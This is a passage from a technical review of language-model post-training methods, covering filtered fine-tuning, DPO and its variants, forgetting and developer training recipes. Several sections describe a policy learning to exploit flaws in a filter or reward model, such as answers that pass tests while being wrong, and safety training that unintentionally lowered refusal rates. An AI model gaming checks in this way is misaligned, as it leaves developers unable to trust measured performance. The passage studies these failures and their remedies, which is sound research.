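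Training doesn't necessarily lead to a bad policy just because the objective allows it. In this example the untrained policy is already at a minimum, so gradient descent wouldn't change it. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem with three choices at each of three steps. The network first imitated three paths and then learned from a single comparison between two of them. Training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to paths that appeared nowhere in the training data, and the compared paths could lose most of their probability. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as expected if many policies fit the data equally well. A single comparison is an extreme case, but real datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers.

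### How a filter selects its own errors

Filtered fine-tuning imitates every answer that passes, including wrong ones. Suppose that a share s of the samples are right, that all of these pass, and that a share f of the wrong answers pass too. The share of the accepted answers that are wrong is

f(1 − s) / [s + f(1 − s)]

With a false-positive rate of 5%, a thousand samples give:

| Samples that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
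|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | about 50 | 83% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, but on hard problems it checks so many more wrong answers that the few it accepts by mistake outnumber the correct solutions.

Capping the number of accepted answers per problem makes this worse. With three problems that match the rows of the table, 16% of the training data is wrong if the developer pools every answer that passes, compared with 40% if each problem contributes the same number of accepted answers. A developer who gives hard problems more weight therefore needs a stricter filter for them.

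The effect of repeated rounds depends on why wrong answers pass the filter. Suppose first that the filter errs at random, so that any wrong answer has an independent 5% chance of passing each time. If the model fits the filtered answers exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 20. Accuracy that starts at 1% then rises to 17%, 80% and 99% over three rounds.

Now suppose that particular wrong answers always pass, such as a program that fails only on inputs the tests leave out. The first exact fit still raises accuracy from 1% to 17%, but every answer the policy gives now passes. Further rounds remove nothing, so accuracy stays at 17% and the measured pass rate at 100%. The policy has improved rather than collapsed, but the developer can't tell from the filter that 83% of its answers are wrong. Real training could do worse than an exact fit if the model learns a general trick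 for passing the filter and applies it to problems it used to solve properly.

Repeated best-of-n filtering with a reward model can make the policy worse. Three exact rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one round of best-of-4,096, so the policy moves along the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. With a = 1 and b = 0.2 again, quality peaks between the second and third rounds, and the policy is worse after the fourth round than after the second. Real fine-tuning won't fit the selected answers exactly, so these round counts are only a guide.

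Results from real runs are harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting when test accuracy on APPS fell in their second round, but faulty tests could have caused a similar drop.

Switching to reinforcement learning doesn't help if the filter stays the same, because a wrong answer that passes earns the full reward. GRPO can amplify this error. If only one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each passing answer when half the group passes. On the hardest problems, a single passing answer is usually a false positive.

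### Stopping early and improving the data

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls. With DPO, a developer can monitor quality by sampling answers at several checkpoints and judging them. Rafailov and colleagues did this with a few hundred prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, which most teams that can train the model can afford. Barla and colleagues' claim that early stopping isn't an option for DPO, because a developer can't monitor the quality of generated answers during training, therefore seems too strong. The developer does need to generate and judge answers, because the validation loss is a poor guide to their quality. The judge should also differ from the reward model or filter used in training, or it will share the flaws that the policy has learned to exploit.

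For RLHF, Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on new comparisons as the policy changes. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, dividing a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by b d log k. With b = 0.2 and d = 3, using four rounds instead of one would raise the score by 0.83 standard deviations. They didn't test this prediction, and it must fail at some point, because otherwise dividing the same distance into more and more rounds would raise the score without limit.

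Another option is to remove poor examples from DPO's data. DPO raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a worse one even if both are bad. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) found in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that low-quality answers hurt DPO more than they hurt RLHF with a separate reward model. Before each pass through the data, the policy writes a new answer to every prompt, and their method drops the pair if a reward model scores the new answer above the preferred one. This improved on DPO in their tests, but it needs a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid. They expect the method to depend less on the reward model's accuracy than online DPO does, because it uses the model only to remove data.

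### Changing the DPO loss

Theorists usually judge a remedy by how much of the answer space the data must cover. For example, if a good policy always gives one answer and that answer makes up 10% of the data, a method whose error depends only on coverage of that policy has a coverage coefficient of 10. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst coverage of any policy, so its coefficient is a million if some bad answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the data. Two modifications of DPO from 2024 are meant to make its guarantee depend only on coverage of a good policy.

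Huang and colleagues' version adds a chi-squared penalty, which changes the implicit reward to

β × [ratio + log ratio]

where the ratio is the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Suppose noisy labels lead the method to put one answer 5 points above an answer whose probability doesn't change. With β = 1, DPO fits this gap by making the overrated answer e⁵, or 148, times as probable. Under the chi-squared version, a factor of about 4.5 is enough. An inflated reward therefore does much less damage.

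Liu and colleagues instead add the ordinary imitation loss on preferred answers, so that the total loss depends on how much probability the policy gives to unseen answers, which the DPO loss alone ignores. In the example with two disagreeing judges, A and B each win once, so the imitation loss applies to both. It is 1.61 for the untrained policy and 6.21 for the policy that gives C 91% of the time.

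Both guarantees require the developer to know something about where the answers in the data came from. Huang and colleagues assume they came from the reference model, while Liu and colleagues need a known policy that the data cover well. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show what can go wrong otherwise. In their example, the data contain many examples of a good answer and one of a bad answer, which happens to win its comparison. With a reward gap of 1, the bad answer would win 27% of the time. They prove that DPO, IPO, SimPO and, for β up to a third, the chi-squared version can then overrate the bad answer. With a probability of at least about 10%, the policy falls short by over 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the policy close to the reference model doesn't prevent this, because closeness to the reference model doesn't indicate how much evidence the data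 contain.

The imitation term works in this example but fails in another, where the initial model already favours a good answer that appears rarely in the data and loses its comparisons by chance. Training then lowers that answer's probability with or without the term.

Rashidinejad and Tian also compared the methods on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after the correction for length:

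| Prompts | Who wrote the answers | Before training | DPO | DPO with imitation term | Chi-squared version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | An existing dataset | 8.0% | 18.5% | 18.3% | 11.1% |
| UltraFeedback | An existing dataset | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.1% | 13.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | The initial model | 33.4% | 40.9% | 39.9% | 42.1% |
| UltraFeedback | The initial model | 33.4% | 44.2% | 46.0% | 44.3% |

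The chi-squared version did much worse than plain DPO on existing datasets, where its assumption fails, and slightly better when the initial model wrote the answers. This fits the theory, but the two halves of the table also start from different models, one much stronger than the other. The imitation term helped in only one of the four tests. Rashidinejad and Tian were testing their own competing method, which beat all of these in every row. Final win rates don't show whether any method had passed its peak.

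### Ensembles and data of unknown origin

A developer can estimate uncertainty without knowing where the data came from by training an ensemble of models on the same task. Where the models disagree, the developer uses the lowest estimate. According to Barla and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation in RLHF. An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its models make, such as a preference for longer responses that is present throughout the data.

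Barla and colleagues adapted the idea to DPO in a method called PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation). It divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. An answer's final probability is the lowest that any policy gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Suppose one policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The lowest values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after rescaling. Averaging the two policies would have given C a probability of 0.35 instead of 0.2.

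Nobody can sum these minimum probabilities over every possible answer, but the method can still sample from the distribution they define. It draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that answer, divided by the probability given by the member it was drawn from. In the example, it would reject half the answers drawn. Rejections become more common as the members disagree more, so for most of their experiments Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the members at each token.

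They trained on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off with two members for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. More members than that made the two smaller models worse, since each member had less data. At their best checkpoints, the methods won the following shares of comparisons:

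| Method | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| Chi-squared version | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO with imitation term | 69.7% | 72.4% |

The curves over time are better evidence about over-optimisation than these figures, because choosing each method's best checkpoint hides any later decline. The ranking of the two older remedies conflicts with Rashidinejad and Tian's results on UltraFeedback, where the imitation term did better than the chi-squared version. The settings and starting models differed, so the ranking may depend on tuning.

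PEPO's theoretical guarantee has little bearing on language models. It covers a finite table of prompts and answers, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that square is about 10⁹⁰ for ten-token answers alone. The guarantee also applies only to the exact whole-answer method, not to the token-by-token approximation. The ensemble members are small sets of added weights that share one frozen model, so memory use is modest, but generating text is slower than with DPO. PEPO also produces a rule for combining several policies, not a single trained model, so developers can't use the result as the starting point for another stage of training.

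## Drift from the base model

A policy can improve on the prompts it trains on while getting worse elsewhere, and its training score won't show the damage. Researchers use the word drift for four different changes:

- The policy's answers to the training prompts move away from the reference model's. This is the drift that the RLHF objective penalises.
- The policy loses older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model trained on chemistry questions may get worse at writing code.
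- The answers lose variety, so the policy gives one kind of answer where it used to give several.
- The policy behaves differently on other prompts in ways that nobody intended. It might start complying with dangerous requests, which isn't a loss of ability.

A policy can drift from the reference model without losing variety. In the three-answer example, the reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A policy that always gives A and the filtered policy, which gives B 80% of the time and C 20%, are both 0.69 nats from the reference model. Two samples from the filtered policy differ 32% of the time, while two samples from the policy that always gives A never differ. The RLHF optimum with β = 1 moves 0.26 nats and gains variety because C becomes more common. Two of its samples differ 63% of the time, compared with 58% for the reference model.

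### Forward and reverse KL

Forward KL has a fixed distribution as its first argument, as in KL(reference ‖ policy), and reverse KL has the policy first. The fixed distribution is the reference model when we measure drift, but in other uses it may be the training target.

RLHF penalises reverse KL from the reference model. Suppose training makes A rarer and gives its probability to B and C in the ratio 4 to 1:

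| Probability of A | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| 0% | 0.69 | Infinite |

Reverse KL hardly changes once A is rare, because the policy seldom gives it. Forward KL keeps growing as A becomes rarer, because the reference model gives A half the time. Reverse KL is more sensitive to new answers. If the policy starts giving an answer 10% of the time that the reference model gives once in a million, reverse KL rises to 1.06 nats and forward KL only to 0.11. Because the RLHF penalty uses reverse KL, it discourages answers that the reference model almost never gives but does little to preserve the ones it often gives.

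### How both answers in a pair become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while both answers lose probability. Suppose the only comparison correctly favours C over B, β is 1, and training produces this policy:

| Answer | True reward | Probability before | Probability after | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
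| B | 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

C now leads B by 1.39, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22. But C is half as probable as before, and the policy gives A, the worst answer, 90% of the time. The mean reward has dropped from 0.6 to 0.15. The RLHF objective would also drop, from 0.6 to −0.24, because it averages over the policy's own answers, including A.

Some fall in the preferred answers' probability is normal, though. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO, so that its answers resemble them. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, in that case,

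average of log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] over preferred answers ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The average log ratio over the reference model's answers is minus a KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average starts at zero and must fall once the policy moves away from the reference model. Even at the RLHF optimum in the example, the average is −0.24, although C has become three times as probable.

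Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this forward KL and found that they rose and then fell, as they did with reverse KL. So, up to a point, models with higher win rates gave the preferred answers less probability. We can't tell from the identity whether a particular fall in probability is harmless, because it doesn't depend on which answers gained the lost probability. It also doesn't apply if the reference model learned from different answers.

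### Displacement towards the opposite answer

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the probability shifts to equally good answers, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic when it shifts to much worse ones.

Earlier explanations blamed limited model capacity, long answers or large datasets. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with, and a single pair of one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

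| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Opposed or doubtful tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

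When "Yes" was preferred over "No", the probability gains went to variants such as a lower-case "yes", which is harmless. The reversals happened when the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing.

A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers and has another list for each token. It scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. DPO moves the text's list in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the two tokens are similar, most of their shared meaning cancels, and what remains may point in a different direction from the preferred token's list.

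Suppose each list held a single number for how strongly a token disagrees, with Yes at −1, No at 1 and Never at 2. Subtracting Never's number from No's gives −1, which points towards agreement. A step of size 1 in that direction raises the score of Yes by 1 and lowers No by 1 and Never by 2. If the probabilities of Yes, No and Never were 10%, 85% and 5% before the step, they are 46%, 53% and 1% after it. No has become more likely relative to Never, as the label requires, but Yes has become more likely relative to both.

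For longer answers, the model's internal representations at each position matter as well. Razin and colleagues add up these representations for the preferred answer to get a total H⁺, do the same for the rejected answer to get H⁻, and define a similarity score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity, and a higher score means that the model represents the two answers in a pair more similarly. Researchers trained separately on five groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these losses.

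### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as the preferred answers and used a reward model to break ties. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

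The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another made them more likely to comply. Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal.

Their remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of these paired a refusal with a compliant answer, and training on them raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Training on the full dataset with an added imitation loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall in refusals, but raised them less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusals dropped again when more were kept.

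Discarding at least 85% of the labels is a serious drawback, and the test was narrow: every training prompt was unsafe, and both models were small and trained on pairs of answers they had written themselves. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction training, where DPO has a good record. Still, the result is a clear case of training moving a model's behaviour in the wrong direction even though every label favoured the right answer.

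### DPO-Positive

Another approach is to penalise any fall in the preferred answer's probability. Pal and colleagues did this in 2024 with DPO-Positive. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives it, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − λ × max(0, −r̂(y_w)))

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The extra term is zero while the preferred answer is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used weights from 5 to 500. In the example where C fell from 0.10 to 0.05, λ = 5 raises the loss from 0.22 to 2.20, well above the untrained policy's 0.69.

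*Rethinking DPO* objects that the penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred answer's probability is close to zero. This seems too strong, because with λ = 5, halving that probability already increases the penalty substantially. The paper's better objection is that DPO-Positive still reaches its optimum when the rejected answer has zero probability and the preferred one doesn't. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.1 reaches this optimum, since the preferred answer, C, has kept its original probability and the rejected answer, B, has none. Its mean reward is only 0.2. The penalty discourages lowering the preferred answer's probability, but the probability taken from the rejected answer can still go to a bad one.

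### What β controls in DPO

The coefficient β sets how far apart DPO must push two answers to fit a given set of labels. If 73% of judges favour one answer, its log ratio should exceed the other's by 1/β. When β is 0.1, that gap is 10, which multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by about 22,000. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes β as an inverse temperature because it determines how quickly the implicit preference model's confidence rises as the gap widens.

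In direct preference optimisation, a higher β usually limits drift, but it directly affects only the gap between the two answers in each training pair. Answers outside the data stay near their original probabilities only if the network happens to generalise that way.

Lee and colleagues adjust β separately for each pair. They use the outputs of the current policy and the reference model to estimate how well the policy would separate the two answers if β were slightly higher or lower, which requires no extra training. If either change would improve the separation, they move β in that direction. They report better results than DPO on general chat benchmarks, and a better trade-off between KL divergence and win rate than a method that periodically replaces the reference model. Their method still measures separation only on the answers in the pair, so it does not solve the problem with unseen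 answers.

Staying close to the reference model is also a drawback when that model is wrong. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* examines pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. DPO's update shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model's ranking, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. If the preferred answer starts at a quarter of the rejected answer's probability, its log ratio of policy to reference probability must exceed the rejected answer's by 1.39 before the policy rates the two equally. With β = 1, the update's weight has by then fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.47, so a low β mostly removes this problem for small gaps but allows more drift.

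### How repeated filtering narrows the answers

In theory, a pass-or-fail filter removes the failures and leaves the passing answers in their original proportions. Real rounds use a limited number of samples, so chance reduces variety. Suppose answers B and C both pass, the policy gives B 80% of the time and C 20%, and each round fits the policy exactly to four accepted answers. There is a 41% chance that the first four include no C, in which case the policy never produces C again.

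On average, each round of training on m accepted answers reduces the chance that two samples differ to 1 − 1/m of its previous value. With m = 4, that chance falls from 32% to 24%, 18% and 13.5% over three rounds. A real model shares what it learns across prompts and never fits the samples exactly, so it should narrow more slowly. Removing duplicates counteracts the narrowing. If the four answers are three Bs and a C, keeping one of each raises C's share of the training data from a quarter to half. The narrowing caused by sampling shrinks as m grows, but repeated best-of-n narrows the policy even with unlimited samples.

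Restarting from the original model each round prevents side effects from building up in the weights, which may be why Singh and colleagues' restarted models did much better on HumanEval. But the new training answers still come from the latest policy, so they won't include a kind of solution that the policy has stopped producing. The restarted model can still produce such solutions if the original model did and the new round of training is light enough to preserve them. This may be how expert iteration kept several styles of solution in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Keeping accepted answers from earlier rounds is a more direct way to restore variety.

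*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues, using an idealised model, that supervised fine-tuning leaves the policy with only the strategies that appear in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works. Filtered fine-tuning lies between the two, because its demonstrations include whichever working strategies the policy happened to sample.

### Mixing in old data

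Developers can also mix in examples of older tasks, a practice known as replay. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse it with a model that gives old behaviour with probability w and new behaviour otherwise. If the two don't overlap and training imitates only new examples, the loss contains the term

log [1 / (1 − w)]

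Suppose a model shows its old behaviour with probability w and a new behaviour otherwise. If every training example shows the new behaviour, the loss on the choice between the two is −ln(1 − w), which is 1.39 when w is 0.75 and falls to zero as w does. Training therefore eliminates the old behaviour, however well the model had learned it. If a share λ of the training examples show the old behaviour, the best value of w is λ.

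They also show that reverse KL towards a target that includes the old behaviour doesn't have this problem. Replay then leaves the target unchanged and only ensures that training batches contain old examples. If the policy gives the old behaviour 5% of the time, about one in five batches of 32 samples will contain none of it.

These theorems favour reinforcement learning partly because their setup gives it a target that retains the old behaviour, while imitation trains only on new data. The setup also makes old and new behaviour compete directly, but a language model can usually identify its task from the prompt. It may therefore keep more than 10% of its old skill when old examples are replayed 10% of the time.

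### Two studies of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on a robotics task and, using Qwen2.5 3B, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. To keep the comparison from depending on a lucky choice of settings, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. They measured older abilities with six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and code. These abilities hardly changed as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after mathematics training.

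One experiment tested what predicts forgetting, using a small network that could train to convergence. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies could score perfectly. Forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

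Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how far the policy moves from the base model, regardless of the training algorithm. As evidence, they worked out which correct labels would move the small network least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, added the comparison that matters most for filtered fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and tested each on the other tasks, competition mathematics and safety. One version imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. Another imitated the starting model's own correct answers, from five samples per prompt, which is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The third used GRPO. The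 table shows how many percentage points the smaller models lost on average on the tasks they did not train on:

| Model and training task | Imitating the 70B model | Imitating its own answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
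| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

GRPO protected old abilities without learning less of the new task. On Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 60.4 points with GRPO and lost nothing elsewhere. When trained to imitate the 70B model, it gained 25.5 points and lost 36.4 elsewhere. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

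Performance in ordinary conversation also changed. The same Llama model initially won 41.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval. After supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge it won 11.6%, and after the arithmetic puzzles it won none. After GRPO it won between 41.2% and 43.1%. A model that falls to zero may still have the knowledge, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt restored abilities that had seemed lost.

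### Why settling on one peak can protect old skills

Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so one might expect reinforcement learning to abandon old behaviour more readily than imitation. Chen and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation where a single bell curve had to move from an old task to a new one. After learning the new task, the curve had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old task under forward KL (imitation) and 0.70 under reverse KL (reinforcement learning).

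The result reversed when Chen and colleagues gave the policy two bell curves, one already covering the old task and the other some distance from the new one. Forward KL took probability from the old curve to cover the new target, and the overlap with the old task fell by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the second curve and left the first almost unchanged. A language model has many separate behaviours, so the two-curve version is the better analogy, though still only an analogy. When they moved the new target further away, reverse KL caused forgetting too.

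### Reinforcement learning or fresh samples

Filtered fine-tuning also trains on the policy's own outputs, so it can help to show whether reinforcement learning itself protects old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the science task with a version of REINFORCE that gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers 0, which makes it filtered fine-tuning with constant resampling. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which lowers the probability of wrong answers but uses a fixed dataset, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Lowering the probability of wrong answers was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to preserve old abilities.

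When Chen and colleagues sampled new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data, filtered fine-tuning matched the accuracy of imitating the 70B model and caused little or no forgetting. Sampling the answers only once was not enough to achieve this. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with plain REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but mostly forgot just as little.

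A short calculation suggests why it matters that samples come from the current policy. Averaged over such samples, ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. If every answer to a prompt passes the filter, imitating fresh samples therefore has no effect on average, and the policy changes only where the filter separates good answers from bad. Once the policy has moved, this average is no longer guaranteed to be zero for stored samples. Further passes over them make the policy favour the dataset's particular wording, including wording unrelated to correctness. This would explain how Chen and colleagues' single-round models could forget so much, even though an exact fit to unlimited filtered answers would give the always-passing policy closest to the original in reverse KL.

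Training on data from elsewhere can also cause little forgetting if it keeps the policy close to where it began. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from another model that had been through reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuned model forgot no more than the other had. Chen and colleagues did something similar with answers saved during a GRPO run and found only slightly more forgetting. Compatibility with the teacher also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports much broader forgetting when a Gemma model imitated a Qwen teacher than when another Qwen model did. The Qwen student also beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on one unfamiliar science benchmark. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reports that other work from 2026 also finds that nearly on-policy data reduces forgetting in supervised fine-tuning.

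### Whether KL predicts forgetting

The claim that KL divergence determines forgetting is less well supported than the finding about fresh samples. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks, and some individual results are hard to reconcile with a single law. Qwen 1.5B moved 3.0 nats when trained on its own MMLU answers and lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while GRPO on Countdown moved it 34.9 nats with a loss of 0.9 points. These figures may not be comparable between tasks, since longer answers can accumulate more KL divergence. But even on MMLU alone, Qwen moved further and lost fewer points when it imitated the 70B model than when it trained on its own answers.

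In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) returned to the science task with the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning again preserved more of the older abilities than supervised fine-tuning did, although it moved the model further from the starting model in KL divergence. They also identified which attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) the starting model used for the task. About 68% of these heads remained in use after reinforcement learning and 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

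This is not a clean replication, because their reinforcement learning started from the supervised model instead of the original one. They also measured KL divergence on prompts from the older tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues used prompts from the new task, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the loss of reward on an old task is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence averaged over that task's own prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 0.10, but for a 200-token answer this allows only 0.0001 nats per token. At 2 nats the bound permits a complete loss. The bound also guarantees nothing about old tasks when developers measure KL divergence only on the new task, as they do in ordinary RLHF.

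The experiments provide weaker evidence about DPO and RLHF than about filtering. Both main studies used rewards that a program could check, so they don't show how much a policy forgets when it trains against a learned reward model. The closest test of DPO used SimPO, which has no reference model to limit drift. The wrong answers in that test also came from an external model, and ordinary DPO on a model's own recent answers might cause less forgetting.

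## When developers use each method

Most developers combine these methods in a single training run. They report what they chose and often why, but they rarely test the alternative on the same model. Their choices are therefore weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons, although they involve much larger models.

### From FeedME to Llama 3

OpenAI used filtered fine-tuning for some of its early commercial models, including text-davinci-002. Its method, called FeedME, fine-tuned models on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the standard form of RLHF to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model.

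Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) with rejection sampling and PPO over several rounds, using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta dropped PPO, explaining that reinforcement-learning algorithms tended to be less stable and harder to scale. In each of six rounds, it trained a reward model, used it only to select the best of several sampled answers to each prompt, fine-tuned on those answers and then ran DPO.

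### Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 3 in November 2024 with three training stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with a verifier. This order lets DPO improve general answers before the more expensive final stage, which used only about 10,000 prompts. Some of the answers in DPO's preference pairs came from the model Ai2 was training. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert explains that such answers help DPO adjust the tokens the model would actually use. He worked on Tülu and Olmo, so he isn't a neutral judge of these recipes.

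Ai2 trained Olmo 3, released in late 2025, in the same three stages but built the preference pairs differently. The preferred answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. Ai2 relied on earlier work on "delta learning", the hypothesis that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than which models wrote them.

These pairs take little work to make, because developers label the larger model's answer as better instead of having a judge compare the two. They probably also reduce the risk of likelihood displacement, since the two answers will often differ substantially. But the larger model's answer isn't always better. If both models answer an easy question correctly, the smaller model's answer is still marked as worse, and the model being trained with DPO may learn little from the pair except the larger model's style.

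The final stage, reinforcement learning, can require far more compute than DPO. Lambert reports that this stage took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 150,000 GPU-hours, for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Performance was still improving when Ai2 had to stop.

DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) relied much more on reinforcement learning and used filtering between two stages of it. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a base model on a small set of reasoning examples, then trained it with GRPO. It sampled answers from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on this mixture and then ran a final stage of reinforcement learning. It also used the filtered data to train smaller models.

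### Specialist models and distillation

As developers added more tasks to reinforcement learning, improving one skill often made another worse. By 2026, several developers were training a separate specialist model for each area and then transferring the specialists' abilities to a single model. In this process, called distillation, the specialists are known as teachers and the single model as the student.

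Lambert and Timbers credit Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with the first clear version of multi-teacher on-policy distillation. After supervised fine-tuning, Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and safety. The student then wrote its own answers, and the relevant specialist scored every token:

token's advantage = log [teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token]

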